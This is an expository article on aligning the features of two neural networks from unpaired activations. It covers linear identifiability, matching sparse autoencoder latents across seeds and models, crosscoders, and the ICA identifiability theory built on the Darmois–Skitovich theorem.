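# Aligning the internal features of two neural networks without shared inputs: what linear identifiability from unpaired data can and cannot establish

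## What does it mean to align two networks' features without shared inputs?

A neural network processes an input by computing a series of vectors, layer by layer. The vector at a chosen layer for one input, or for one token of a text (a word or part of one), is called an activation. Activations carry enough information about the input that a simple classifier can often detect from a language model's activations whether the text is in French or mentions a dog. Properties that a network represents in this way are called its features. Feature alignment is the task of finding which feature in one network corresponds to which feature in another. It is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, and it draws much of its theory from statistics.

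The usual way to align two networks is to run both on the same inputs and see which parts of their activations vary together. Unpaired alignment has no shared inputs to use. Suppose one laboratory has stored a million activations from a middle layer of its language model, computed on one set of documents. A second laboratory has stored a million activations from a different model, computed on different documents, and neither laboratory shares its model or its texts. Training fixes no common numbering of coordinates, so coordinate 17 in the first model has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the second. Each set of activations forms a cloud of points in its own high-dimensional space. The question is whether the shapes of the two clouds are enough to work out which features correspond.

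### Features as directions, and why their labels are worth moving

Most work on features assumes that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write this linear representation hypothesis as a formula in which an activation is approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by the value of its feature on that input. The activation for a French text about a dog would include a "French" vector, a "dog" vector and many others. These directions need not line up with single neurons. If two features sit on two separate neurons and we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the activation holds exactly the same information as before. Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can therefore miss a correspondence between their features.

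A network can also represent more features than its activation space has dimensions, which is called superposition. Shi and colleagues give a minimal example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that the first feature is active, −1 means the second is, and 0 usually means neither is. The only ambiguity is that h is also 0 when both are active. If each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p², which is tiny for rare features.

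The standard tool for separating such features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. The list usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. It is best to call these directions "SAE latents" rather than "features", as Shi and colleagues do, because it still has to be shown that a given latent matches something the network represents.

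People or other language models then write a description of what activates each latent, and alignment could let researchers reuse those descriptions across models. Normally, every new model needs its own SAE, descriptions and checks, repeated work that Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call a "transparency tax". They instead fitted a map between a labelled SAE space, built on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the activations of other models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and they put the saving at one to two orders of magnitude. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models. It kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieved, and descriptions written for its latents also applied across models. Researchers can also transfer steering vectors, which they add to activations to change a model's output. *Transferring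 Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes moving them between two Gemma models. Vectors that switch the language of the response transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

Puri and colleagues fitted their maps on 500,000 sequences that both models had processed, and Ognev and colleagues also needed shared text. Using shared text is the better approach when both models can be run. The unpaired problem matters when shared inputs are unavailable. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) mention sharing knowledge across data-privacy barriers and auditing the security of proprietary vector databases. In biology, imaging and sequencing both destroy the cell, so no single cell can yield both measurements, as Sturma, Drton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal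 Representation Learning*.

### The linear model

The simplest model in which one can ask the question precisely assumes that both networks represent the same n underlying quantities. Collect them in a vector s. Statisticians call its entries latent sources: unobserved variables that the model assumes were mixed together to produce the data. For a given input, the first network's activation x and the second network's activation y are

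x = As and y = Bs.

A and B are the mixing matrices. Column i of A is the direction along which the first network represents source i, and column i of B is the direction for the same source in the second network. (Both equations leave out a constant offset, which one removes by subtracting the mean activation.) If A is square and invertible, then s = A⁻¹x, and substituting this into the second equation gives

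y = BA⁻¹x.

The matrix M = BA⁻¹ is the alignment map. It sends the first network's activation on an input to the second network's activation on the same input.

For example, let A have columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let B have columns (0, 2) and (1, 3). An input with sources s = (3, 1) gives x = (4, 1) in the first network and y = (1, 9) in the second. The matrix BA⁻¹ has rows (0, 1) and (2, 1), and it maps (4, 1) to (1, 9). It also maps each column of A to the corresponding column of B, so a label attached to a direction in the first network can be transferred to the corresponding direction in the second.

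The map M = BA⁻¹ does not determine the columns of A and B. Replacing A with AC and B with BC, for any invertible matrix C, leaves M unchanged, because BC(AC)⁻¹ = BA⁻¹. Someone who knows M exactly can therefore translate every activation without knowing which directions are the features.

The assumption that A is invertible also matters. Under superposition, A has more columns than rows, so it isn't invertible, and an alignment map may not exist, whether linear or nonlinear. Suppose the first network stores f₁ − f₂ and the second stores f₁ + f₂. The first network's activation is 0 both when the two features are 0 and when they are both 1, but the second network's activation is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. No function of the first network's activation can therefore give the second's in both cases.

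### What unpaired data contain

With paired data, finding M is ordinary regression. In the noiseless model above, n linearly independent pairs determine M. Without pairs, we have only the separate distributions of x and y, which Sturma and colleagues call the marginal distributions.

Here, a network's marginal is the distribution of its whole activation vector, although statisticians also use "marginal" for the distribution of a single coordinate. This marginal includes every dependence among the network's coordinates, such as which ones rise together, where the points cluster, and which combinations never occur. Unpaired data does not include the joint distribution of x and y, that is, which activation in one network goes with which in the other.

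The covariances within each network constrain M but don't determine it. If Σₓ and Σᵧ are the two covariance matrices, the true map satisfies MΣₓMᵀ = Σᵧ. For activations with 1,000 coordinates, this gives 500,500 equations for a million unknown entries, which leaves about half the degrees of freedom unfixed. Any further constraints must come from properties of the two activation distributions that covariance doesn't capture.

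How much the shape can help depends on what "unpaired" means. In the mildest case, both networks processed the same documents, but one of the activation files was shuffled. Every activation still has a true partner in the other file, and the task is to find the permutation that matches them. Syrota and colleagues call this the permutation regime. They prove that pairwise distances almost surely determine the exact order if the distances between data points are the same in both networks. This holds even for data spread evenly over a sphere.

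In the independent regime, the two files hold activations on different documents drawn from one population, so activations in one file have no true partners in the other. The sources s still have the same distribution on both sides, so M still carries the first marginal exactly onto the second, and a method can search for maps with that property. But if the sources evenly cover a sphere, no method can recover M, because every rotation of the sphere gives a map with the same property. A method that does well on shuffled pairs may therefore fail on separate samples, so success in one kind of experiment should not be taken as evidence of success in the other.

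The problem is worse when the two models' inputs come from different populations, such as contracts for one and news stories for the other. If a tenth of the contracts and half of the news stories are in French, the French source has a different distribution in each collection. The true M then does not map one marginal distribution onto the other, so any map that matches the two exactly is wrong.

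The two laboratories could be in either of the last two positions, depending on how they chose their documents. These positions depend on the inputs that produced the stored activations, not on the data used to train the networks. Syrota and colleagues align models of lung cells that had no training cells in common.

### How much of the correspondence is wanted

"Aligning features" can also mean recovering more or less of the correspondence. *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures* (Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu, 2024) uses a model in which these possibilities are easy to distinguish. Each data set is a linear mixture of shared sources c, which appear in both data sets, and private sources, which appear in only one.

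The least ambitious target is the shared subspace, which requires finding a linear projection for each network that keeps the shared sources c and discards the private ones. The projections yield Θ₁c and Θ₂c, where Θ₁ and Θ₂ are unknown invertible matrices that need not be equal. If c is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, rotating either result still leaves the two distributions in agreement, but the same document maps to two different points.

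Getting Θ₁ = Θ₂ is a stronger result and amounts to recovering the whole linear map on the shared part. Matching individual sources one to one is the most demanding target. Timilsina and colleagues do this by adding independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods that recover statistically independent sources from their linear mixtures.

The linear map M is enough for many uses. If the first network already has a labelled SAE, M maps each labelled direction into the second network, so there is no need to find the second network's features separately. The shared subspace alone shows where the two networks overlap, but not how to translate directions between them. Claiming that a particular latent in one dictionary is the same as a particular latent in another requires a one-to-one matching.

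That claim assumes that each network has a well-defined list of features to match, which is doubtful for SAE latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on activations from the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a latent had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs, but a distinct group recurred in almost none. The latents in that group still spanned much the same subspace from run to run. If dictionaries trained on the same network do not fully match across seeds, we should not expect a complete matching between two different networks, though it may still be possible to match subspaces.

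### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives the textbook definition, which requires any two parameter values that produce the same data distribution to be equal. In practice, researchers usually allow some stated ambiguity, such as the order of the sources. In unpaired alignment, M is identifiable if only one matrix is compatible with the two networks' exact marginals.

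*Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the standard counterexample, in which two data sets are both uniform on a circle. Any rotation aligns the two distributions, so collecting more samples doesn't help distinguish the correct rotation from the infinitely many wrong ones.

A map can be identifiable even when we lack the data or the algorithm to find it. One of Gulrajani and Hashimoto's conditions for a unique map relies on decomposing a table of third moments (averages of products of three coordinates). This decomposition is sensitive to noise and computationally intractable in general, so the map can be unique and still hard to find. Syrota and colleagues likewise prove that their objective has a single best solution, but the objective is non-convex, so a solver may stop somewhere else. A failed run therefore does not show that the map is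 unidentifiable. The opposite mistake, treating a perfect match as proof that the map is unique, is easier to make and arguably more dangerous, because an algorithm can match two clouds perfectly and return one of several maps that fit equally well.

### Three meanings of "linear identifiability"

The literature uses "linear identifiability" for at least three different results, and a theorem about one is easily taken for a theorem about another.

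Roeder and colleagues use linear identifiability to describe a relation between equally good models. They consider networks that score each possible output by an inner product between a representation of the input and a vector for that output, as GPT-2 does when it predicts the next token. If two such networks assign the same probabilities to every output on every input, and the outputs are varied enough, then their representations differ only by an invertible matrix. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) uses identifiability in a closely related sense, to mean that a network's representation is a linear transformation of the true latent variables in the world. If two networks both meet this standard without losing any of the variables, their representations are linearly related to each other. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove a version of identifiability for classifiers,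 but they also show that the best encoder is generically nonlinear once the representation has fewer dimensions than the latent variables that matter for the labels.

Results of this sort are a reason to believe that a matrix M exists. They offer no way of finding it from unpaired activations.

The ICA literature studies when the sources and mixing matrix of a single data set can be identified. If x = As and the sources s are independent and otherwise suitable, the distribution of x determines the columns of A up to order and scale. This is stronger than a linear relation because it picks out individual directions, but it applies to only one network at a time. Sturma and colleagues stress that solving each data set separately does not determine which sources in one correspond to which sources in the other.

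Gulrajani and Hashimoto use the term differently, to mean that only one linear map carries one distribution onto the other. The two laboratories need this property. If T₁ and T₂ both carry the first distribution onto the second, then T₂T₁⁻¹ carries the second distribution onto itself, so it is a symmetry of that distribution. The map is therefore unique exactly when the second distribution has no linear symmetry other than the identity.

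These properties don't always hold together. When two independent sources follow the same exponential distribution, ICA recovers both directions in each network, but exchanging the sources changes neither marginal, so at least two linear maps fit. If the sources are dependent and their joint distribution has no symmetry, the map is unique even though the assumptions of ICA fail. If the activations were exactly Gaussian, two networks with identical predictions could still be related by a single matrix, but no amount of unpaired data would be enough to identify it.

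## How are features matched across networks when both see the same inputs?

Researchers who can run two networks on the same text can check which features respond to the same passages. Most current methods do this with SAE latents. For each latent j, the SAE's encoder computes a value hⱼ, which is usually zero, and its decoder stores a direction dⱼ. The sum of the terms hⱼdⱼ, plus a constant, approximates the activation. Two latents can therefore have similar values across inputs or similar directions, which are quite different kinds of similarity.

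### Correlating values on the same text

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of language models on the same web text and recorded the value of every sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent at every token. They matched each latent in one model's SAE to the most strongly correlated latent in the other's. If both models have a latent for French, the two should have high values at the same tokens, even if the networks represent French along different directions. The method requires both models to split the text into the same tokens, so they compared only models with a common tokenizer.

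Every latent has a best match, even if the match is poor. Lan and colleagues therefore dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had nothing in common, and cases where several latents had the same best match. Typically about 20% of pairs remained. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the directions of the remaining pairs scored 0.70 on a measure of linear agreement, against 0.009 for random pairs. Agreement between the distances within each set of directions was much weaker, at 0.195. These scores describe only the minority of latents that passed the filters and are weak evidence about the rest.

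Ognev and colleagues extended the comparison to models with different tokenizers. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so they widened the window of tokens in each model until all the windows contained the same text, and kept the activation at the last token of each. They trained a separate SAE for each of four models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with around a billion parameters. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in another model was 0.45. Several latents could share the same match, so a one-to-one matching could not give a higher median.

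The same procedure gave 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different random seeds, so part of the mismatch between models comes from the SAEs themselves. However, this comparison used only one pair of seeds.

We cannot compute any of these correlations from unpaired data, because they depend on the average of the product hⱼhₖ over shared inputs. If a "French" latent and a "dog" latent are each active on 1% of tokens and take similar values when active, we cannot tell which is which from their individual distributions.

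### Why directions are not a substitute

The cosine between two decoder directions can be computed without any inputs, but it is only meaningful when both directions lie in the same activation space. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates and Gemma 2 9B's have 3,584, so the cosine between a direction from one model and a direction from the other is undefined.

Even if the two networks' activation spaces have the same dimension, we can't match features by the cosine between their directions, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, if "dog" has the direction (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in the other, the cosine is 0. We can rotate the second network's activation space by 90 degrees and adjust the weights that read from it, which makes the cosine 1 without changing the network's behavior. If we knew the alignment map M, we could compare Mdⱼ with dₖ,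 but M is what we are trying to find.

Matching features can have different directions even when two networks share a space. CLIP and similar models have one network for images and another for text, trained to place matching images and captions close together in a single space. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on the image and text vectors of four such models, then matched latents by how strongly they were active together on images and their captions. Even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the directions usually differed.

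They checked this with 65 human-labelled object categories, picking the image latent and the text latent that best detected each one. The mean cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, or a cosine similarity of about 0.49. Instability in the SAEs could explain some of this distance, but image–text pairs were further apart than image–image or text–text pairs from independently trained SAEs. Matching by direction would have missed many of these correspondences.

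Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two kinds of similarity place no constraint on each other, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. They measure activation similarity by

ρⱼₖ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²]E[hₖ²]),

where E is an average over inputs. This is 1 when the two values are always proportional and 0 when the latents are never active together.

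The proof consists of two examples. In the first, every activation is zg, where g is a fixed direction and z is positive. Two latents both have decoder direction g, but one is active only when z is at most 2 and the other only when z is above 2, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In the second, every activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent has decoder direction g₁, the other has g₂, and both always have the value z, so their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

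Suvorikova and colleagues also consider causal similarity, which compares how removing each latent's contribution changes the network's output. If the rest of the network acts as a fixed matrix J, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ. It is therefore 0 for latents that are never active together, even if they have the same direction. Two nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects if the later layers ignore the component they share. Because this measure compares outputs, one could also define it for two networks with the same output vocabulary but different activation spaces. It would still need shared inputs, because it compares the effects of both latents on the same text and averages the results.

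### One-to-one matching and the random seed

Matching each latent separately to the most similar one in the other network can give several latents the same match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent a has similarity 0.9 with p and 0.8 with q, while latent b has 0.85 with p and 0.1 with q. Matching a with p leaves b with q, for a total of 1.0. Matching a with q and b with p gives 1.65. The algorithm takes a table of similarities as its input, so it needs paired data only if computing those similarities does.

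Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used it to test how much an SAE depends on its random seed. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. Because both worked in the same activation space, Paulo and Belrose could compare their directions.

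They ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the cosines between encoder vectors and those between decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. Choosing each latent's nearest neighbor instead of a one-to-one match barely changed the figure, so the matching rule doesn't explain the result.

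For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared. Adding seeds helped only slowly, and with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of latents still appeared in just one. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet its cosine with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses features that another run would have found.

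These percentages depend on how one trains the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of their feature values were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest values for each input. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries trained with such a penalty, had found more than 90% overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than 50% of SAE features stay the same across seeds, and that frequent, semantically clear features tend to be the most stable.

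Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They also use the Hungarian algorithm but report the mean cosine over all matched latents, which reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This result is closer to the 42% figure than it looks. If 42% of latents had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.69, the mean would be about 0.80, but only 42% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

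Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If every activation is an exact combination of at most k directions, different combinations always give different activations, and the data cover enough combinations, then the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. But the theorem uses a set of k × (m choose k)² examples for a dictionary with m latents. With 32,768 latents and k = 128, as in the SAEs of Ognev and colleagues, this is more than 10⁷⁰⁰ examples. The theorem explains how consistency could arise, but no real data set is large enough for it to guarantee a unique dictionary for an SAE of that size.

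Many latents also appear to persist as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that an SAE recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as its size increases. They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is an easier test than the one Paulo and Belrose used, because only the decoder directions had to agree and the larger dictionaries offered more candidates. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that SAE latents are mostly accidents of training.

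### Splitting, absorption and partial matches

A one-to-one matching also fails when two dictionaries divide the same information differently. In feature splitting, one dictionary might have a single latent for French text, while another has separate latents for French news and French fiction. In feature absorption, a specific latent represents some of the cases that a general latent would otherwise cover. For example, a latent for words that begin with L might be inactive on "lion" because the "lion" latent already carries that information.

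Suvorikova and colleagues handle such cases with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost. They give each latent a mass proportional to its energy, E[hⱼ²], and scale the masses in each dictionary to add up to 1. A transport plan is a table whose entry Pⱼₖ is the amount of mass that moves from latent j in the first dictionary to latent k in the second. Each row must add up to the mass of its latent in the first dictionary, and each column to the mass of its latent in the second. Moving one unit of mass from j to k costs 2(1 − ρⱼₖ). They choose the plan that minimizes the total cost plus a small penalty, which spreads the mass out and makes the solution unique.

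In this model of splitting, the "French" latent and its two replacements have the same direction, and each replacement is active on part of the French text. If the two parts have equal energy, the transport plan sends half of the original latent's mass to each replacement, and the original's activation similarity with each is √0.5, or about 0.71. With five equal parts, the similarity would fall to about 0.45. A one-to-one matching would then leave four of the five replacements unmatched, while the transport plan would still match all five to the original.

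For absorption, suppose that 10% of the energy of the "begins with L" latent comes from the word "lion". Its counterpart in the second dictionary is inactive on "lion", and a merged latent represents both the word and its first letter instead. The plan sends 90% of the "begins with L" latent's mass to its counterpart and 10% to the merged latent. The original "lion" latent and the merged latent have an activation similarity of 1 because their values are proportional. But the merged latent's direction also includes the direction for L. If the "lion" and L directions contribute equally, the merged direction's cosine with the original "lion" direction is 0.71.

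These fractions are exact when the matching includes only the latents in the example. The absorption fractions also assume that the general and specific latents have proportional values on "lion" and that the spreading penalty approaches zero. In a full dictionary, the same mass can also go to any of the other latents.

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but only compared SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. In one comparison on TinyStories-1M, two latents both responded to "mom" and "dad". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. The first latent is close to being a part of the second, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether they are the same feature.

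In the three larger models, weak latents accounted for far more of the disagreement between seeds than their share of the energy would suggest. The latents that held the top 50% of the energy accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement, while those that held the lowest 10% accounted for 28–40%. Disagreement also varied with the topic of the text on TinyStories-1M, where it was 2.6% higher for stories about family than for stories about animals. With ten seeds, the three larger models showed no clear difference between the topics.

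Splitting may partly result from how researchers set up the SAE. Peng and colleagues found that a latent for words beginning with "a" became harder to recover as the dictionary grew, then easier again at the largest sizes. The dip in recovery disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per input as the largest ones.

Transport with the costs above still needs paired data. Each network's own activations are enough to compute the masses, but the costs require E[hⱼhₖ], which depends on shared inputs. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a different cost, matching latents from different layers of GPT-2 and of Gemma 2 2B by comparing the distributions of activations on which they respond. A method for two unrelated networks would need a cost that does not assume a common space or common inputs.

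### Training one dictionary on both networks

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on both networks. For each pair of activations, two encoders compute values for the same list of latents. The crosscoder averages the two values for each latent and keeps only the latents with the largest averages. Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations. Each latent has a direction in each network, so the two directions are already matched. If the direction in one network is close to zero in length, the latent is specific to the other network.

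Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. They trained on 100 million pairs of activations from matching text, and one of their two comparisons was between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. To test the alignment, they took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and translated it through the shared latents into Qwen's space. Adding the translated direction made Qwen behave very similarly.

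Standard crosscoders tend to overstate how much two networks share, because a latent reduces the training loss more if it helps reconstruct both networks' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some latents for each network. In a simulation with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that only one network had, but it also wrongly marked more shared concepts as exclusive to one network.

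Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary works on a similar principle, but it can also process one model's activations alone. When it did so, its latents had a median correlation of 0.785 across the four models, compared with 0.45 for separate SAEs. However, the latents did not play identical roles in each model. Scores for how clearly a description fitted a latent correlated above 0.9 between models, while scores for its effect on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46.

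In an earlier version of their experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the loss term that required each model's values to reconstruct the other models' activations. Each model's own reconstruction hardly changed, but the variance that one model's values explained in another's activations fell from 60% to 4%. A single dictionary can therefore reconstruct several networks well even when its latents do not correspond in a usable way. Without paired data, one cannot compute this loss term, and good reconstruction would not reveal this mismatch.

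### What "the same feature" can mean, and the ceiling it sets

In the linear model, two directions correspond when they carry the same source, even if the directions differ. If two latents recovered that source perfectly, their values would be proportional on every shared input, so their activation similarity would be 1. This is the sense of "the same feature" that a theorem about unpaired data could support. It does not imply that the two networks use the feature in the same way. The direct way to check such a match is to test it on held-out paired data.

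SAE dictionaries vary between training runs, which limits how well any method can do on such a check, even one that finds the alignment map M exactly. The first network's dictionary, once translated by M, should agree with the second network's SAE no better than two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds agree with each other. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, that would be about 42% of latents for their Pythia SAEs and 30% for their Llama SAEs. A method that matched only 35% of latents might therefore have found the right map.

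The ceiling could be lower when the two laboratories have different documents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same embedding model's activations for different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. Directions from principal component analysis, which follow the greatest variance in the data, matched in at most 15% of cases. SAE directions therefore depend much less on the collection of text than principal component directions do, but many still change with it.

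This ceiling applies to matching two separately trained dictionaries. It does not limit how accurately a method can recover M. Joint training can exceed the ceiling, but it needs paired inputs, which the two laboratories lack. In the shared dictionary, the correlation between models was 0.785, compared with 0.77 for two seeds of one model.

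## When does one network's activation distribution determine its latent sources?

Without shared inputs, each laboratory can still study its own network's activations. If the distribution of those activations determined the columns of A in the linear model x = As, the laboratory could find its network's feature directions without labels or a second network.

Linearity alone does not determine the sources. As *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) points out, the mixing matrix AC and the sources C⁻¹s produce exactly the same activations as A and s for any invertible matrix C. ICA rules out most of these alternatives by assuming that the sources are statistically independent. If "French" and "dog" are independent sources, learning that a text is French does not change the probability of any value of "dog".

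Even then, we can reorder the sources and their columns, or multiply a source by any nonzero number and divide its column by the same number, without changing the activations. Earlier, we used an A with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the sources (3, 1) gave x = (4, 1). The columns (−2, −2) and (1, 0) with sources (−0.5, 3) give the same activation, and the new sources are independent whenever the old ones are. The data can therefore determine the line along which the network represents "French", but not the length of the vector or which direction along the line means "more French". *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) also notes that we can move a constant from a source into the offset. Researchers usually give every source mean 0 and variance 1, which leaves only the order and the signs undetermined.

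### The Darmois–Skitovich theorem

To show that nothing else is ambiguous, we need a theorem that Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich published independently in 1953. Take independent random variables u₁, …, u_N and form two linear combinations of them:

v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N and v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N.

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every uᵢ that enters both with a nonzero coefficient is Gaussian. (A constant counts as a Gaussian with zero variance.)

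Two sums of independent sources usually depend on each other if they share a source. For example, let u₁ and u₂ be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because a sum of 2 forces the difference to be 0. Two such sums can be independent only if every source they share is Gaussian.

The proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of u is φ(ω) = E[exp(iωu)], where i is the imaginary unit. It determines the distribution of u, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of their characteristic functions. Write ψ for its logarithm, which exists near ω = 0. Because the uᵢ are independent, the logarithm of the joint characteristic function of v₁ and v₂ is a sum with one term for each uᵢ. Because v₁ and v₂ are independent, it is also a function of ω₁ plus a function of ω₂. Hence

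ψ₁(a₁ω₁ + b₁ω₂) + … + ψ_N(a_Nω₁ + b_Nω₂) = g₁(ω₁) + g₂(ω₂).

This is a severe restriction, since the terms on the left mix ω₁ and ω₂ while those on the right keep them apart. The simplest case is v₁ = u₁ + u₂ and v₂ = u₁ − u₂, with finite variances. The left side is then ψ₁(ω₁ + ω₂) + ψ₂(ω₁ − ω₂). Differentiating once with respect to ω₁ and once with respect to ω₂ removes the right side and leaves

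ψ₁″(ω₁ + ω₂) = ψ₂″(ω₁ − ω₂).

We can change ω₁ + ω₂ while holding ω₁ − ω₂ fixed, so both sides must be constant. That makes ψ₁ and ψ₂ quadratic, and a characteristic function that is the exponential of a quadratic belongs to a Gaussian.

*On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) handles the general case by combining three older results. The first, a lemma that needs no derivatives, shows that if no two of the pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) are proportional, every ψᵢ with both coefficients nonzero is a polynomial of degree at most N. The second, Marcinkiewicz's theorem, excludes degrees above two, because the exponential of a polynomial is a characteristic function only for Gaussians and constants. If some pairs are proportional, the proof merges the corresponding variables into a single variable, shows that it is Gaussian, and applies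 the third result, Cramér's theorem, by which independent variables with a Gaussian sum are each Gaussian.

### From independent outputs to the true sources

Suppose the laboratory tries an invertible matrix W and finds that the outputs z = Wx are independent of each other. It doesn't know A, but x = As, so

z = WAs = Gs, where G = WA.

If source sᵢ enters two different outputs, then sᵢ must be Gaussian, because the outputs are independent linear combinations that share it. A non-Gaussian source can therefore enter at most one output. It must enter at least one, because G is invertible and so has no column of zeros.

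Suppose that at most one source is Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source enters only one output, and no two of them can enter the same one, because their columns in G would then be proportional and G would not be invertible. If all n sources are non-Gaussian, each output therefore contains exactly one source. If one source is Gaussian, the other n − 1 enter n − 1 different outputs, so the remaining output contains only the Gaussian source. The Gaussian source can't enter any other output, because that output and the remaining one would then not be independent.

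Either way, G has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column, so it is a scaled permutation. The outputs are the true sources in some order, each multiplied by a nonzero number, and the columns of W⁻¹ are the columns of A, reordered and rescaled.

Comon (1994) built ICA on this result in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*. For an invertible A and independent, nonconstant sources, the distribution of x determines A up to order and scale if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The argument above involves only two outputs at a time, so it is enough for the outputs to be pairwise independent. With 1,000 outputs, this means checking 499,500 two-dimensional distributions instead of one 1,000-dimensional distribution.

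*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* (Theis, 2004) gives a more direct proof, using the fact that variables are independent exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of their log characteristic function is diagonal everywhere. The calculation for u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂ used a simple case of this fact when it set a mixed second derivative to zero.

If the mixing can be nonlinear, assuming that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian is no longer enough to identify them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the additional assumptions needed, such as time structure or an observed variable that changes the source distributions.

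### Why two Gaussian sources cannot be separated

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives

z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,

and these are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If the network represented "French" along the first axis and "dog" along the second, its activations would have exactly the same distribution as if the two features lay along the diagonals.

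Gaussian sources leave only their own columns of A undetermined. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, restate a classical theorem that the columns of the non-Gaussian sources are unique up to order and scale, as long as no two columns of A lie on the same line. In a network with 900 non-Gaussian and 100 Gaussian sources, we could still recover the 900 non-Gaussian directions, but we would know only the subspace that the other 100 span.

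### Whitening and the search for a rotation

Most ICA algorithms estimate W in two steps. The first is whitening, which subtracts the mean activation and applies a linear map that makes the covariance matrix the identity. If the sources have variance 1, the whitened activations are Qs for some matrix Q, and their covariance is QQᵀ. Because this covariance is the identity, Q must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

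Whitening uses all the information in the covariance. Principal component analysis also uses only the covariance, and it always returns perpendicular directions, so it could not recover an A with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

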